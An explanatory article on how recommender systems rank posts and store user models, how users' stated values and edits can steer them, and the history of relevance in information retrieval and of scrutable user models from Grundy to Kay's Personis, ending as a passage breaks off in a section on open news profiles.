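# Recommender systems, users' stated values and user control over preference models

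## How a recommender chooses, and what stated values are

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person who has not typed a search query. Such systems fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram and X, the home pages of YouTube and Spotify, and the suggestion boxes of online shops. Instead of a query, they use stored data about the person, mostly records of what they clicked, liked, shared or watched to the end. The industry calls these recorded actions engagement.

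Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's behaviour, from stated preferences, which people express when asked or given a way to do so. The two often disagree, so researchers and some platforms have tried to make recommenders use what people say as well as what they click. How far that can work depends a good deal on how the recommender works.

### One post on its way to a feed

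*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) describes, in simplified form, the design that most large recommenders share. Moderators and their software first remove items that break the rules. Retrieval, a fast and rough search, then narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. Ranking gives each candidate a score. Many systems then re-rank the top items, comparing them with one another and changing their order, for instance so that one subject does not fill the screen.

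X, formerly Twitter, is a useful example because it has published much of its code, first in 2023 and again, with its current ranking weights, in August 2026. Suppose a viewer, Ruth, opens her For You feed just after a stranger has posted photographs of a clock he restored. According to the description that X (2026) published with its code in May, posts reach the candidate pool by two main routes. One collects recent posts from accounts Ruth follows, and the other searches everything else, including the stranger's post. For this search, a neural network turns Ruth's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, a second network turns every post into a list of the same length, and the system keeps the posts whose lists best match hers. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and posts from accounts or containing words she has muted.

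If the clock post survives, a larger model predicts what Ruth would do with it. X lists fifteen predictions, including the probability that she likes the post, replies, opens the photograph or follows the author, and that she presses "not interested", mutes or blocks him, or reports the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.

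X adjusts some scores after the sum. By the same blogger's reading, it multiplies the score of a post from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and it reduces a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score. The fifty highest-scoring posts go forward, final checks remove a few, and Ruth gets thirty-five. She will probably see the clock post if it ranked twelfth, but she won't if it ranked sixtieth.

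### The ranking score

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write the sum in its general form:

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i)

Here u is the user and i is the item. Each fₖ is a signal, usually the predicted probability that the user will take a particular action on the item, and wₖ is the weight on that signal. A few signals don't depend on the user, such as the likelihood that a post breaks the platform's rules. Weights can be negative, and X uses negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting.

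Two signals are enough to show what the weights do. One is the predicted probability that a person will click on a post, and the other is the predicted probability that they would say, if asked, that the post was worth their time. Platforms do ask such questions, in what Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) call item-level surveys in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. A small random share of users sees these surveys, and a model trained on the replies can estimate how everyone else would have answered.

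| | Predicted click | Predicted "worth my time" | Score with weights 1 and 0 | Score with weights 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If all the weight is on clicks, A ranks first. If the survey answer gets half the weight of a click, B ranks first, with a score of 0.50 to A's 0.40. The two posts tie at 0.35 when the survey answer's weight is 0.25. Only the weight changes the order, since the posts and the predictions about the reader stay the same.

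The choice of weights is therefore a value judgement. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) likewise treats estimating how users will react as forecasting, and setting what each reaction is worth as a judgement by the platform. Better data would make the numbers in the first two columns more accurate, but the platform would still have to decide whether a worthwhile quarter of an hour should count for half a click or ten clicks.

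Platforms mostly choose weights by A/B tests, in which they split users at random, give each group a different setting and keep the one that does better. Someone still has to judge what counts as better. Cunningham and colleagues describe measures at three levels, starting with tests of a week or two that look at clicks, views or quality scores. Above these are team goals measured over six to twelve months, and then company goals such as revenue or the number of people who open the app each day. A platform that keeps whichever weights bring the most people back has judged that return visits are what matter, but this judgement is harder to see when it is made in the choice of a higher-level goal. Even with a goal chosen, finding the right weights is not simply a matter of running tests, since the industry specialists at the workshop behind that paper had no agreed method for finding the weights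 that keep users longest.

Published weights are easy to misread. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that they multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. In the August 2026 code, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of minus 234, but this doesn't mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as some claimed. Say Ruth has a one in ten chance of liking the clock post and a one in ten thousand chance of reporting it. The possible like adds 0.05 to the post's score, and the possible report subtracts about 0.023. Much of the weight on reports only makes up for their rarity, and the number alone doesn't show how much of it expresses disapproval.

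A big change in a weight does not always change the feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023) said that Twitter's release that year was the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. The weights then were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. By August 2026 X had cut the reply weight to 5.0. Li and Gao put the new weights into their simulation of the older algorithm, which was built on posts about the 2024 US election. The order of posts hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between old and new, where 1 means an identical order. A likely reason is that the predictions tend to rise and fall together, so a post likely to draw replies is often likely to draw likes too. Posts A and B changed places because each scored higher than the other on one of the two signals. Reweighting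 matters most in cases like theirs, which are also the cases where what people do differs from what they say.

### What the system stores about a person

A user model is whatever a system keeps about a person to predict what they want. One kind is an embedding, the list of numbers that stood for Ruth during retrieval. Embeddings place people and posts in the same space so that similar things lie close together. With only two numbers, Ruth might be (0.9, 0.1), the clock post (0.8, 0.2) and a post about a football transfer (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying Ruth's numbers by each post's, position by position, and adding the results gives 0.74 for the clock post and 0.18 for the transfer post, so retrieval takes the clock post.

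Nobody gives the positions in a real embedding a meaning, although the toy version misleadingly suggests that the first number could be called "likes craft" and the second "likes football". Real embeddings are also longer (256 numbers in the small demonstration model that X released), and training adjusts the numbers until the predictions are accurate. Ruth could print her embedding and learn nothing from it, and if she changed the fortieth number, she would not know what she had asked for.

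The other kind of user model is a list of topics or a few sentences of text. Ruth's might be "Restores clocks. Enjoys long videos about how machines work. Tired of election news." She can read that, notice that the last part went out of date in November, and delete it. Researchers call such a model scrutable, meaning that a person can read, understand and correct it. In 2026, Instagram and Facebook users can edit profiles of roughly this sort.

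A text description is incomplete because people put only a small part of their preferences into words, as Carroll and colleagues point out, and a system has to infer the rest from behaviour. Practical designs therefore tend to keep both an embedding and a text description. A platform could generate the paragraph describing Ruth but continue to rank with the embedding alone, in which case her correction would change only the paragraph.

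### Interests, preferences and values

People state interests, preferences and values, and software designers often treat these as the same thing. An interest is in a topic, such as clocks. A preference is about particular items or kinds of item, such as "Never recommend me war movies" or "more films with the mood of *Her*, but not about AI"; Carroll and colleagues include versions of both in their sample requests. A value is a general standard that a person endorses, such as honesty or tolerance. Their example of wanting respectful posts from people who see things differently comes closer to a value.

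Stray and colleagues use a broader definition from the design literature, in which values are what a person or group considers important in life. They use posts about football to show why a topic is not a value. One post may invite friends to watch a match together, which serves connection, while another reports the score and injuries, which serves knowledge. Both would get the same topic label. A value also applies across topics. Someone who cares about respectful argument presumably wants it in posts about both football and taxes, but might follow a political account that they enjoy even though it falls well short of that standard. A feed based on their interest would then differ from one based on their value.

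Stray and colleagues compiled a list of about thirty values, including privacy, mental health, tolerance, entertainment and duty. They drew on earlier compilations and a workshop whose participants nearly all lived in the United States, and they do not claim that the list is universal. Several of the values conflict. For example, free expression conflicts with safety when one user sees another's opinion as a threat, so a person who endorses both values has not yet said what the feed should do in that case.

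A value can affect a ranking only after someone turns it into a measurement. For a news service that wanted readers to meet several political viewpoints, Stray and colleagues describe writing a question that human raters can answer about a set of articles, collecting their answers, and training a model to predict them. Such a question can leave out much of what "tolerance" means. Variety of viewpoints also doesn't fit the formula for the ranking score, because it is a property of a set of posts and fₖ(u, i) scores one item at a time. X designed its ranking model to score each candidate without access to the others, so variety has to be added afterwards, at the re-ranking stage.

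### Seeing, understanding and changing

Transparency means that a person can see the model or the code. In August 2026, X added a settings page called "Under the Hood". Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* (2026) that users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can get a data file there on how the ranking system has affected their account and posts. The file lets them see these effects, but they have to go elsewhere to change anything.

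Access to a recommender's code is not enough to understand it, even for experts. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's 2025 code release, roughly 615,000 lines, backwards from the finished timeline to the parts that produce it. They could read the whole filter that removes posts labelled as spam by Grok, X's language model, but the release did not define spam. All thirty ranking weights they found were set to zero in the public code, with the real values kept elsewhere. X has since published weights, but they keep changing. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's running commentary on the releases, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August 2026 to 55.72 by December.

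Control is the power to change what appears later, and users can have it without any insight into the model. For example, muting a word works even for someone who has never heard of embeddings. But Stray and colleagues warn that feeling in control is different from having control, and mention placebo controls, which do nothing but can still be satisfying to use. A scrutable profile is meant to give users both insight and control, but the only way to know whether it gives them control is to edit it and compare the feeds.

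Stated values can therefore steer a recommender only if they can be turned into a ranking and if a person's edits to what the system holds about them change what it shows. Turning values into a ranking requires a signal that measures something like respectful disagreement well enough, and a weight that somebody is prepared to defend. To take full effect, an edit must change retrieval as well as ranking, because reordering the candidates cannot add a post that was never retrieved.

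## Relevance in early information retrieval

People debated how a machine could tell what a person wants long before anyone built a feed. In the 1950s, some libraries and companies began to search their documents by computer, and the field of information retrieval developed around this problem, with relevance as its central concept. Saracevic (2007), in a review of the literature on relevance, notes that the term entered the field almost unnoticed because the first discussions were about irrelevant documents, or "false drops". In 1955, Kent and three colleagues proposed two measures of a search that are still standard. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds, and precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant. Both measures depend on someone being able to say which documents are relevant.

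At a conference in 1958, the information scientist Brian Vickery distinguished relevance to a subject from relevance to a user. If a zoologist asks for papers on jaguars and the system returns one that she wrote herself, the paper is on the right subject but is of no use to her. Much of the later dispute was over which kind of relevance a system should aim for, and whether it could achieve relevance to a user at all.

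### Relevance as a probability

In the late 1950s, libraries tagged each document with index terms. An indexer judged each term as either applying or not, and a search returned every document whose tags matched the request, in no useful order. Maron, Kuhns and Ray (1959), in *Probabilistic Indexing*, a report for the company Ramo-Wooldridge, argued that both the tags and the requests were unreliable. One term can stand for several subjects, one subject can go under several terms, and the terms in a request are only a rough guide to what the person needs. Narrowing the request loses relevant documents, while broadening it brings in more irrelevant ones.

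Their remedy came from communication theory. A good receiver on a noisy line works back from the message that arrived to the message that somebody probably sent. A library computer could likewise work back from a request to the documents that would probably satisfy it. For this, the indexer gives each term a weight between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The weight estimates how likely someone who wants the content of a document would be to use that term when asking for it. The library also keeps statistics on how often people use each document. Bayes' theorem, a standard rule for reversing a probability, combines the two. In modern notation:

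P(D | I) = P(D) × P(I | D) / P(I)

D stands for a user getting a particular document and finding it relevant, and I stands for a request that uses a particular index term. P(I) is the same for every document, so the ranking depends only on the document's popularity, P(D), multiplied by the weight of the term, P(I | D). For example, two documents might carry the term "jaguar". The first has a weight of 0.9 and accounts for 1% of the library's successful requests, and the second has a weight of 0.6 and accounts for 3%. The products are 0.009 and 0.018, so the second document ranks higher although the term fits it less well. Maron and colleagues described this use of popularity as "the statistical analogue of 'recommendation'".

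In probabilistic indexing, a search succeeds when the person finds the retrieved document relevant, and the computer only predicts that judgment. In *An Historical Note on the Origins of Probabilistic Indexing*, Maron (2008) recalled that the aim was to replace yes-or-no thinking about retrieval with probabilities. Ranked results are the most visible consequence of that change.

The account does not explain why a person finds a document relevant. They might like its subject or its author, or it might be the first thing they understood. The weights were an indexer's guess at how other people would phrase their requests, although the 1959 report described how to estimate the true figure by showing a document to a sample of users and asking whether they would have used the term. For convenience, the popularity statistics counted only requests that produced a relevant document, so they left out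 people who found nothing relevant.

Maron and Kuhns published the theory in a journal in 1960. According to Mizzaro's *Relevance* (1997), a history covering about 160 papers, they also distinguished a document's relevance to a request from its relevance to the need behind the request, and found by experiment that the two were related. This was a fairly weak finding, and other researchers studied the difference for the next decade and a half.

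### Topic match or usefulness

William Cooper complained in *A definition of relevance for information retrieval* (1971) that there was no agreed definition, and offered one taken from logic. A stored sentence is relevant to a yes-or-no question if it belongs to a minimal set of premises from which the answer follows. For a sentence s and an answer r, there must be a set of premises M such that:

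s ∈ M, M ⊨ r, and M without s ⊭ r

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies". Suppose the question is "Can Nala swim?" and the library holds three sentences: "All jaguars can swim", "Nala is a jaguar" and "Nala lives in Belize". The first two together imply that she can, and neither is enough alone, so both are relevant. The third is about Nala but does not help answer the question, so it is not relevant. The set of premises has to be minimal because otherwise any sentence could be added to it, the answer would still follow, and every sentence in the library would count as relevant. A document is relevant if at least one of its sentences is.

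By this standard, a search succeeds if it returns part of an argument that settles the question, regardless of who is asking. But the definition is exact only for yes-or-no questions put to a system that stores its information in a formal language, which excludes requests like "something good on jaguars". A worse problem remains even where the logic works perfectly, because the definition counts a statement as relevant even if the person asking already knows it. "Nala is a jaguar" would be relevant to a question from Nala's own keeper.

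Two years later Cooper himself argued that retrieval systems should be judged by their utility, meaning how useful their results are to the person. Mizzaro reports that Cooper listed factors that have little to do with topic, including accuracy, credibility, recency and who the author is. Under this standard, a system fails if it returns ten accurate papers on the right subject that the person has already read.

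Patrick Wilson, also in 1973, tried to repair the logical definition. His concept of situational relevance depends on a person's situation, goals and existing stock of information. He also counted evidence that makes an answer more probable without proving it. A report that nine out of ten zoo jaguars swim would therefore be relevant to whether Nala swims, and it would matter more to a keeper planning a moat than to a visitor. The statement that Nala is a jaguar would not be relevant to the keeper, because he already knows it.

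Utility and situational relevance are closer to what people want from a search, but a system of the 1970s received only a few index terms and had no information about the person's goals or what they had read. Wilson thought it desirable to index writings by their possible usefulness to individuals but saw little hope of doing so. Robert Fairthorne had objected more strongly in 1963, arguing, in Mizzaro's summary, that once the individual user is considered, any text is relevant to any request from some point of view. He wanted to measure relevance using only the words of the document and the request. In the early 1970s, Foskett proposed keeping both notions under different names. Relevance to a request would be public, and specialists in a field could settle it by consensus, while "pertinence" to a person's need would be private. In 1984, Ellis called the resulting problem a paradox, because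 the closer researchers come to using real relevance, the less they can measure it.

The case for topic match thus rested largely on the hope that outsiders could check it, which they could do, though not very well. Lesk and Salton found in 1968 that requesters and outside judges agreed on only 30% of relevance judgements. Barhydt devised a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and reported an average of 0.35. Cuadra and Katter identified 38 variables that shift a judgement, such as the document's style and difficulty and the way the judge has to express an answer. Judges who knew more about a subject tended to be stricter.

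Lesk and Salton also found that the disagreements did not change which retrieval method performed better, which helps explain why the laboratory tradition continued. If that holds generally, outside judges are good enough for comparing two systems, even though they are a poor guide to what any one person wants. The Cranfield experiments of the 1960s worked this way, and so has TREC, a series of retrieval contests that the US government's standards institute has run since 1992. According to Saracevic, in the purest form of this approach a query represents the user, and nothing else about the user is considered.

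In *Relevance*, Saracevic (1975) tried to bring some order to the dispute by treating relevance as a measure of how effective the contact is between a source of information and its destination. He also noticed that nearly every definition described relevance as the degree of some relation, such as fit or utility, between something like a document and something like a request, as determined by somebody. This common form is useful because it shows where people who appear to disagree about relevance are specifying different relations, things being related, or judges. Fairthorne, for example, defined relevance as a relation between two sets of words, while Cooper (1973) defined it as a relation between a document and a person's purposes, which only that person is well placed to judge.

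It remained unclear whether a document must match the searcher's topic to be useful. Soergel argued in 1994 that it must. In this account, a document is topically relevant if it can help to answer the question, pertinent if the person can also understand and use it, and useful if it also tells them something new. Against this, Saracevic's 2007 review cites work by Swanson and Smalheiser, who read separate literatures together and found connections between medical phenomena that nobody had linked before. Clinical tests later confirmed the connections. A researcher on one of those topics needed papers on the other, but would have missed them by searching for her own subject. A topic match is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for usefulness.

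### Rocchio's relevance feedback

A system that cannot know a person's purposes in advance can still ask for their reaction. In *Information search optimization and interactive retrieval techniques*, Rocchio and Salton (1965) observed that different people need different kinds of service from the same system, and that a single keyword search usually gave poor results. They concluded that users should help determine the search strategy. Rocchio's method for this, developed in Salton's experimental retrieval system SMART, became known as relevance feedback.

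The system first turns every document and the query into a list of numbers with one position for each term. These lists resemble the embeddings in a modern recommender, except that every position has a meaning that a person can read. The system ranks the documents by how well their lists match the query and shows the best ones. The user marks some as relevant and others as not relevant. The system then moves the query towards the first group and away from the second, and searches again:

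q′ = a q + b (mean of relevant documents) − c (mean of non-relevant documents)

Here q is the old query and q′ is the new one. The constants a, b and c set the weights of the old query, the accepted documents and the rejected documents.

Let the three positions stand for "jaguar", "cat" and "car". Someone types "jaguar", so the query is (1, 0, 0). They accept a document that contains "jaguar" and "cat", which is (1, 1, 0), and reject one that contains "jaguar" and "car", which is (1, 0, 1). With a = 1, b = 0.75 and c = 0.15, the new query is:

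(1, 0, 0) + 0.75 × (1, 1, 0) − 0.15 × (1, 0, 1) = (1.6, 0.75, −0.15)

The table scores four new documents against both queries, using the same multiplication that matched Ruth with the clock post.

| Terms in a new document | Score with the old query | Score with the new query |
|---|---|---|
| jaguar, cat | 1 | 2.35 |
| jaguar, car | 1 | 1.45 |
| cat | 0 | 0.75 |
| car | 0 | −0.15 |

Unlike the old query, the new one separates documents about the animal from those about the car. It also finds documents about cats that never use the word "jaguar", which the first search would have missed. So the user's judgement changes which documents the system retrieves as well as their order.

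The constant for rejected documents, c, is small because the rejected document also contains the word "jaguar", so subtracting it takes weight away from the word the user asked for. If c were 2, the new query would give "jaguar" a weight of −0.25, and the system would rank documents lower for containing the word. Many later systems take only positive feedback, which is equivalent to setting c to zero. Others subtract only the highest-ranking rejected document, and in some comparisons this was the most consistent variant.

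Relevance feedback was an early way for a user's judgement to change the system's model of what they need. The user judges examples as good or bad, and the computer works out which words separate the two groups. The user doesn't have to explain, for instance, that they mean an animal and not something else with the same name. In some recent recommenders, users can type that kind of explanation instead.

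Feedback also partly avoided the dispute over definitions, since a person could mark a document as relevant for any reason. But the formula doesn't take that reason into account. If the user rejects the document about cars because it is twenty years out of date, the formula still reduces the weight of "jaguar" and "car", because it uses only terms. A judgement about usefulness therefore changes the topic of the search. The "not interested" button on a modern feed has a similar weakness, as the person pressing it may be tired of the subject, the author or the tone.

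### The probability ranking principle

Under the probability ranking principle, a system should rank documents in decreasing order of their estimated probability of relevance or usefulness to the person who made the request. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, examined when this is the right way to rank them. The principle applies whether the system estimates topic match or usefulness.

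Ranking documents by their probability of relevance maximises the expected number of relevant documents among the first ten, which is the sum of their ten probabilities. If a document further down has a higher probability than one of the ten, swapping them raises the sum, and no swap can raise it further once the ten documents most likely to be relevant are at the top. The same is true for any other cut-off. Chen and Karger, in *Less is More*, confirm that this principle is provably optimal for a system that aims to return as many relevant documents as possible, but they add that many people would be satisfied with a few.

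Robertson credited Cooper with a counterexample in which that difference matters, and *Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents* (2013) gives the figures. Of 150 people who make the same request, 100 would be satisfied by any one of documents 1 to 9, and the other 50 only by document 10. The system can't tell which group a person belongs to. Documents 1 to 9 each have a 2/3 probability of satisfying the person and document 10 has a 1/3 probability, so the principle ranks document 10 last.

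| Order | Useless documents read first by the 100 | By the 50 | Average over all 150 | Relevant documents among the first two, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, … 9, 10 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 1, 10, 2, … 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10, 1, 2, … 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

Moving document 10 up to second place does not hurt the larger group, because document 1 has already satisfied them. It saves each member of the smaller group eight useless documents, and the average number of useless documents per person falls from 3 to 1/3. But the order that follows the principle is still the best by the measure in the last column. Better probability estimates would not settle which measure to use, because the probabilities in the example are already correct. Someone has to choose whether to count relevant documents or people who found what they needed.

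Robertson argued that the principle failed here because it considers each document on its own. Once a person has read document 1, document 2 is worth little to them, however high its initial probability. Goffman had argued in 1964 that a measure of relevance must account for the relations among documents. The ranking score of a modern feed has the same limitation, because it also rates one post at a time.

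Robertson found that the validity of the document-by-document approach depends on the information the system uses to make its decisions. In Cooper's example, a system that knew which group a person belonged to could rank separately for each group, and document 10 would come first for the group of 50. A better user model would therefore solve the problem in that example, but it would help less with a single person who has several interests. If Ruth wants clocks on two evenings out of three and local news on the third, a system that can't tell the evenings apart has the same problem, and ranking by probability can fill her whole screen with clocks. Calibrated recommendation lists later addressed this problem by showing a person's interests in proportion.

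*When is the probability ranking principle suboptimal?* (1992) lists two conditions besides the requirement that people assess each document independently. The probabilities must be calibrated, so that about 70% of the documents given a 70% chance of being relevant turn out to be relevant. They must also be certain, rather than known only to lie within a range such as 50% to 90%. If any of the three conditions fails, another order may serve the person better.

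The principle also treats relevance as a yes or a no, and the probability expresses only the system's uncertainty about which it is. Robertson and Belkin (1978), in *Ranking in Principle*, separated the probability that a document is relevant from the degree to which it is relevant. One document might be almost certain to help a little, while another has an even chance of being exactly what the person needs. They concluded that ranking by degree or by probability alone is inadequate, and that no single principle can replace both. The only general solution would be to examine how every possible ranking affects the user. Ten documents have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so they looked for practical approximations.

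### Clicks in place of judgements

All these methods needed relevance judgements. Laboratories paid judges or recruited experts, and relevance feedback relied on people willing to mark their results. Both sources were far too small for a web search engine, but its servers could record which results people clicked, at almost no cost and without any extra effort from users. By the early 2000s researchers were training search rankings on these records.

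Clicks had an advantage over outside judges' assessments because they came from the person who needed the information, at the time she needed it. Lesk and Salton's outside judges had agreed with such people only 30% of the time. A user who skips a paper she has already read, or prefers a source she trusts, is acting on some of the factors that Cooper wanted to include under utility. In that respect, click data brought search engines closer to the user's side of the earlier dispute over relevance.

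A click, however, records a decision made before reading. A person sees a title and a few lines of text and guesses that the page will help. *Click Efficiency* (2011) calls this perceived relevance and distinguishes it from the relevance of the document itself. According to the paper, a search engine should rank results by perceived relevance multiplied by actual relevance if people become less likely to give up on the list as the perceived relevance of what they see rises. Suppose a page with an enticing title and little substance has a perceived relevance of 0.8 and an actual relevance of 0.2, while a duller-looking page has 0.4 and 0.7. The products are 0.16 and 0.28, so the duller-looking page should come first. Ranking by clicks alone would put the enticing page first, and the mistake could not be detected from the clicks. Actual relevance has to be measured in another way, such as by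 having someone who has read the page judge it.

The position of a result also affects whether people click it. People start at the top and often stop early, so the first result gets clicks partly because it is first. A system that simply counts clicks will therefore tend to confirm its own earlier ranking. One partial remedy researchers found was to compare a clicked result with the ones above it that the person skipped. If someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, the system can record that the third looked better than those two, but it can't infer anything about the results below.

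Rejection is harder to infer from clicks. Users of Rocchio's relevance feedback marked documents as not relevant, but a missing click can mean that the person disliked the look of a result, never saw it, or found the answer in the preview. People usually click on a result just to read it, whereas users of relevance feedback knew that their marks were instructions to the system and could withhold them from a page that was entertaining but unhelpful.

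A search engine has the user's query, so a judge can compare the words "jaguar habitat" with a page about sports cars and see that the page is a poor match, however many people clicked on it. Ruth's feed has no query, so an outsider can't check the clock post in the same way. A platform that ranks posts by the probability of a click applies the probability ranking principle with clicks in place of relevance, and Ruth's own opinion of the post counts only if someone asks her for it.

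## Early user models that people could inspect and correct

*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes Grundy, a computer program that suggested novels to people at a terminal. Grundy based its suggestions on what it could infer about the reader, as a librarian does when a request gives little detail. It stored a readable description of each person, along with the reasons for every entry, but people could not view their own descriptions. Later researchers built systems that let people do so and tested whether this improved the recommendations.

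### Grundy's stereotypes

Rich chose not to have people write their own profiles, because they would find it annoying and the profiles would be inaccurate. Psychologists had found that people report poorly on their own mental processes and tend to describe themselves by what sets them apart from the group they are in. Grundy therefore asked users for a few words about themselves and inferred the rest from stereotypes.

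A stereotype in Grundy was a list of traits. Most traits had a value between −5 and 5, and each had a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. The "sports person" stereotype, for instance, gave thrills a value of 5 with a rating of 700, and romance a value of −5 with a rating of 500. Events called triggers activated the stereotypes. The name John activated "man", and a user's statement that they didn't watch television activated a stereotype of someone educated and serious. One stereotype could also activate another. For example, "scientist" activated "atheist".

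Several stereotypes usually applied to the same person, and they could conflict. For a numerical trait, Grundy averaged their values, giving more weight to those with higher ratings. One user said she was a feminist and an intellectual, and Grundy inferred from her name that she was a woman. The three stereotypes gave different values for her piety, so Grundy recorded −3 with a modest rating of 423 and listed all three as justification.

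To choose a book, Grundy picked one of the person's more certain and distinctive traits at random, gathered novels that suited it, and compared each with the whole profile. It then described the best match, focusing on the features the person seemed likely to enjoy. If they rejected the book, Grundy used the stored justifications to look for the mistake. In Rich's sample conversation, a user called John Greene includes "jewish" among the words he uses to describe himself, and Grundy infers that he has liberal politics and an interest in religious questions. It suggests a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun, and he says no. Grundy asks in turn about the character development, the romance, the politics and the theme of man's relationship to God. The last is the problem, so Grundy corrects that entry and stops asking.

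Such answers also changed the stereotypes themselves, which Rich had written with almost no data:

new value = (c × old value + value for this user) / (c + 1)

The constant c determines how slowly a stereotype changes. If c is 9, a user's value of −1 changes a stereotype's value from 4 to 3.5. A conflict also lowered the ratings of both the stereotype and its triggers, because Grundy couldn't identify which was wrong. In a trial with 23 people, the "man" stereotype's values for fast plots and suspense fell considerably. Rich had meant it to describe American men in general, but the men who used Grundy were mostly intellectuals.

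Participants said they might like 72% of Grundy's suggestions (102 of 141), compared with 47% of books picked at random (54 of 114). But Grundy also used the profile to choose which features of a book to mention, whereas the descriptions of the random books mentioned features chosen at random. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better descriptions rather than better choices of book.

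Grundy stored the information a person would need to check its model of them, but used it only to choose which questions to ask. John Greene could correct the entry about religion once Grundy asked about it, but he couldn't look up the entry about his politics or find out that it came from the word "jewish".

### Kay's scrutable models

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, designed user models for people to read. *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (Kay, 1994) described a coach for users of a text editor and an adviser that recommended films. Both came with tools for viewing the user model, which helped people make sure it was correct. In *Learner Control* (2001), Kay defined a scrutable model as one that shows its owner its conclusions and the processes that led to them.

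*Personis* (Kay, Kummerfeld and Lauder, 2002) presented a server for user models that stores evidence about a person and leaves the conclusions until later. According to the *Introduction* in the software's documentation, when an application has new information about a person, it sends this to the model as evidence. The model adds the time, source and type of evidence, and appends the record to a list. When an application later requests information about the person, a filter selects the evidence that the application is allowed to use, and a procedure called a resolver works out an answer.

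Ruth's list for election news might look like this:

| Date | Source | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October | News app | Observed | Opened 14 election stories this week |
| 20 October | Video app | Observed | Watched a whole debate between candidates |
| 12 November | Ruth | Stated | Not interested |

The first two rows show Ruth why she gets so many election stories. She adds the third row to overrule them, but they stay on the list. A resolver that gives priority to what people say will now classify her as not interested, while one that counts the rows for and against will classify her as interested, by two to one. An application can choose any of the allowed resolvers, so Ruth's correction works only if the chosen one gives it enough weight. Similarly, the effect of survey answers on a ranking score depends on how much weight they are given.

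Kay argued for scrutability mainly because people should be able to feel in control. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (2001), she imagined a reader of a personalised newspaper wondering what other readers saw and whether she was missing something. The article also cited the European data protection directive of 1995, which gave people the right to get their data in an intelligible form, with any available information about its source.

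*Learner Control* gives further reasons. A user model contains personal information, so the person should have access to it and control over it. They can also judge whether it is correct, which helps answer the objection that such systems infer too much from too little. Programmers become more accountable when they know the person will be able to see the model. But errors get fixed only if the person's corrections take effect, so a placebo control would not be enough.

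Kay was writing about teaching systems, which keep a model of what each student knows. A model that students can see is called an open learner model. Several systems in the 1990s showed students the model through a "skillometer", a display of their estimated progress on each skill. Kay considered this a good first step, although each one belonged to a single program, had little room on the screen and measured progress by the system's standards. She wanted students to be able to examine and correct the model, or temporarily change it to describe a more advanced student and see how the teaching changed. Reading the model might also help them reflect on their progress and plan what to learn next, even if they never edited it.

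Students can overrate themselves, so Kay proposed keeping what they say they know separate from what the system observes when they solve problems. This works fairly well for knowledge, because the system can check a student's claim to understand subtraction by setting a few problems. A recommender has no equivalent test for what people want to see. If a user says she is tired of election news and then opens three more election stories, her clicks don't prove she was wrong.

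Kay acknowledged several drawbacks. Scrutable systems are harder to build, and the extra choices can distract students from learning. The model may also contain terms that its owner doesn't know, such as "minuend", the number from which another is subtracted. Many people would rarely look at their model, and some would prefer the teacher to stay in charge. She thought people should be able to take control when they wanted to, even if they rarely did.

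### Adjusting the recommendations

Some later experiments gave people control over their recommendations but did not let them inspect or correct the user model. Two took place on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by University of Minnesota researchers. In one, Harper and colleagues let people adjust how popular or how recent the films on their list were (*Putting Users in Control of their Recommendations*, 2015). People rated the adjusted lists much more highly than the originals and preferred different settings, so a single default would not have suited everyone.

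In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (2015), Ekstrand and colleagues studied a menu that let MovieLens users change the algorithm behind their recommendations. About a quarter of users tried it, and most of them switched only a few times before settling on an algorithm. The most popular choice was matrix factorisation, which represents each person and film by an embedding. Another personalised method was almost as popular, and far fewer people chose a list based on average ratings.

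TasteWeights, which Bostandjiev, O'Donovan and Höllerer presented in 2012, showed people more of how it worked. It recommended music using information from Wikipedia, Facebook and Twitter. A diagram connected a person's tastes to these sources and to the recommendations, and sliders let the person change how much each part counted. In the evaluation, the explanations and controls made people more satisfied and the recommendations more relevant.

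In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) say there is solid evidence that control makes people more satisfied, even when it reduces accuracy. For films and music, a person's own opinion of the list is a sensible measure of success, but it may be biased, since people could think better of a list because they helped shape it. Outside judges can check for this bias if the recommendations serve a task with an agreed goal.

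### An experiment in which editing did harm

In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007) tested news profiles that people could inspect and correct. Earlier results had been mixed. They cite a 1996 study by Koenemann and Belkin, in which people performed 15% better when they could see and change the words that relevance feedback added to their search. But in Waern's 2004 study of news profiles, editing improved poor profiles and usually harmed good ones. Waern's participants couldn't see the effect of an edit until the next batch of news arrived, and Ahn and colleagues expected people to do better if they saw it immediately.

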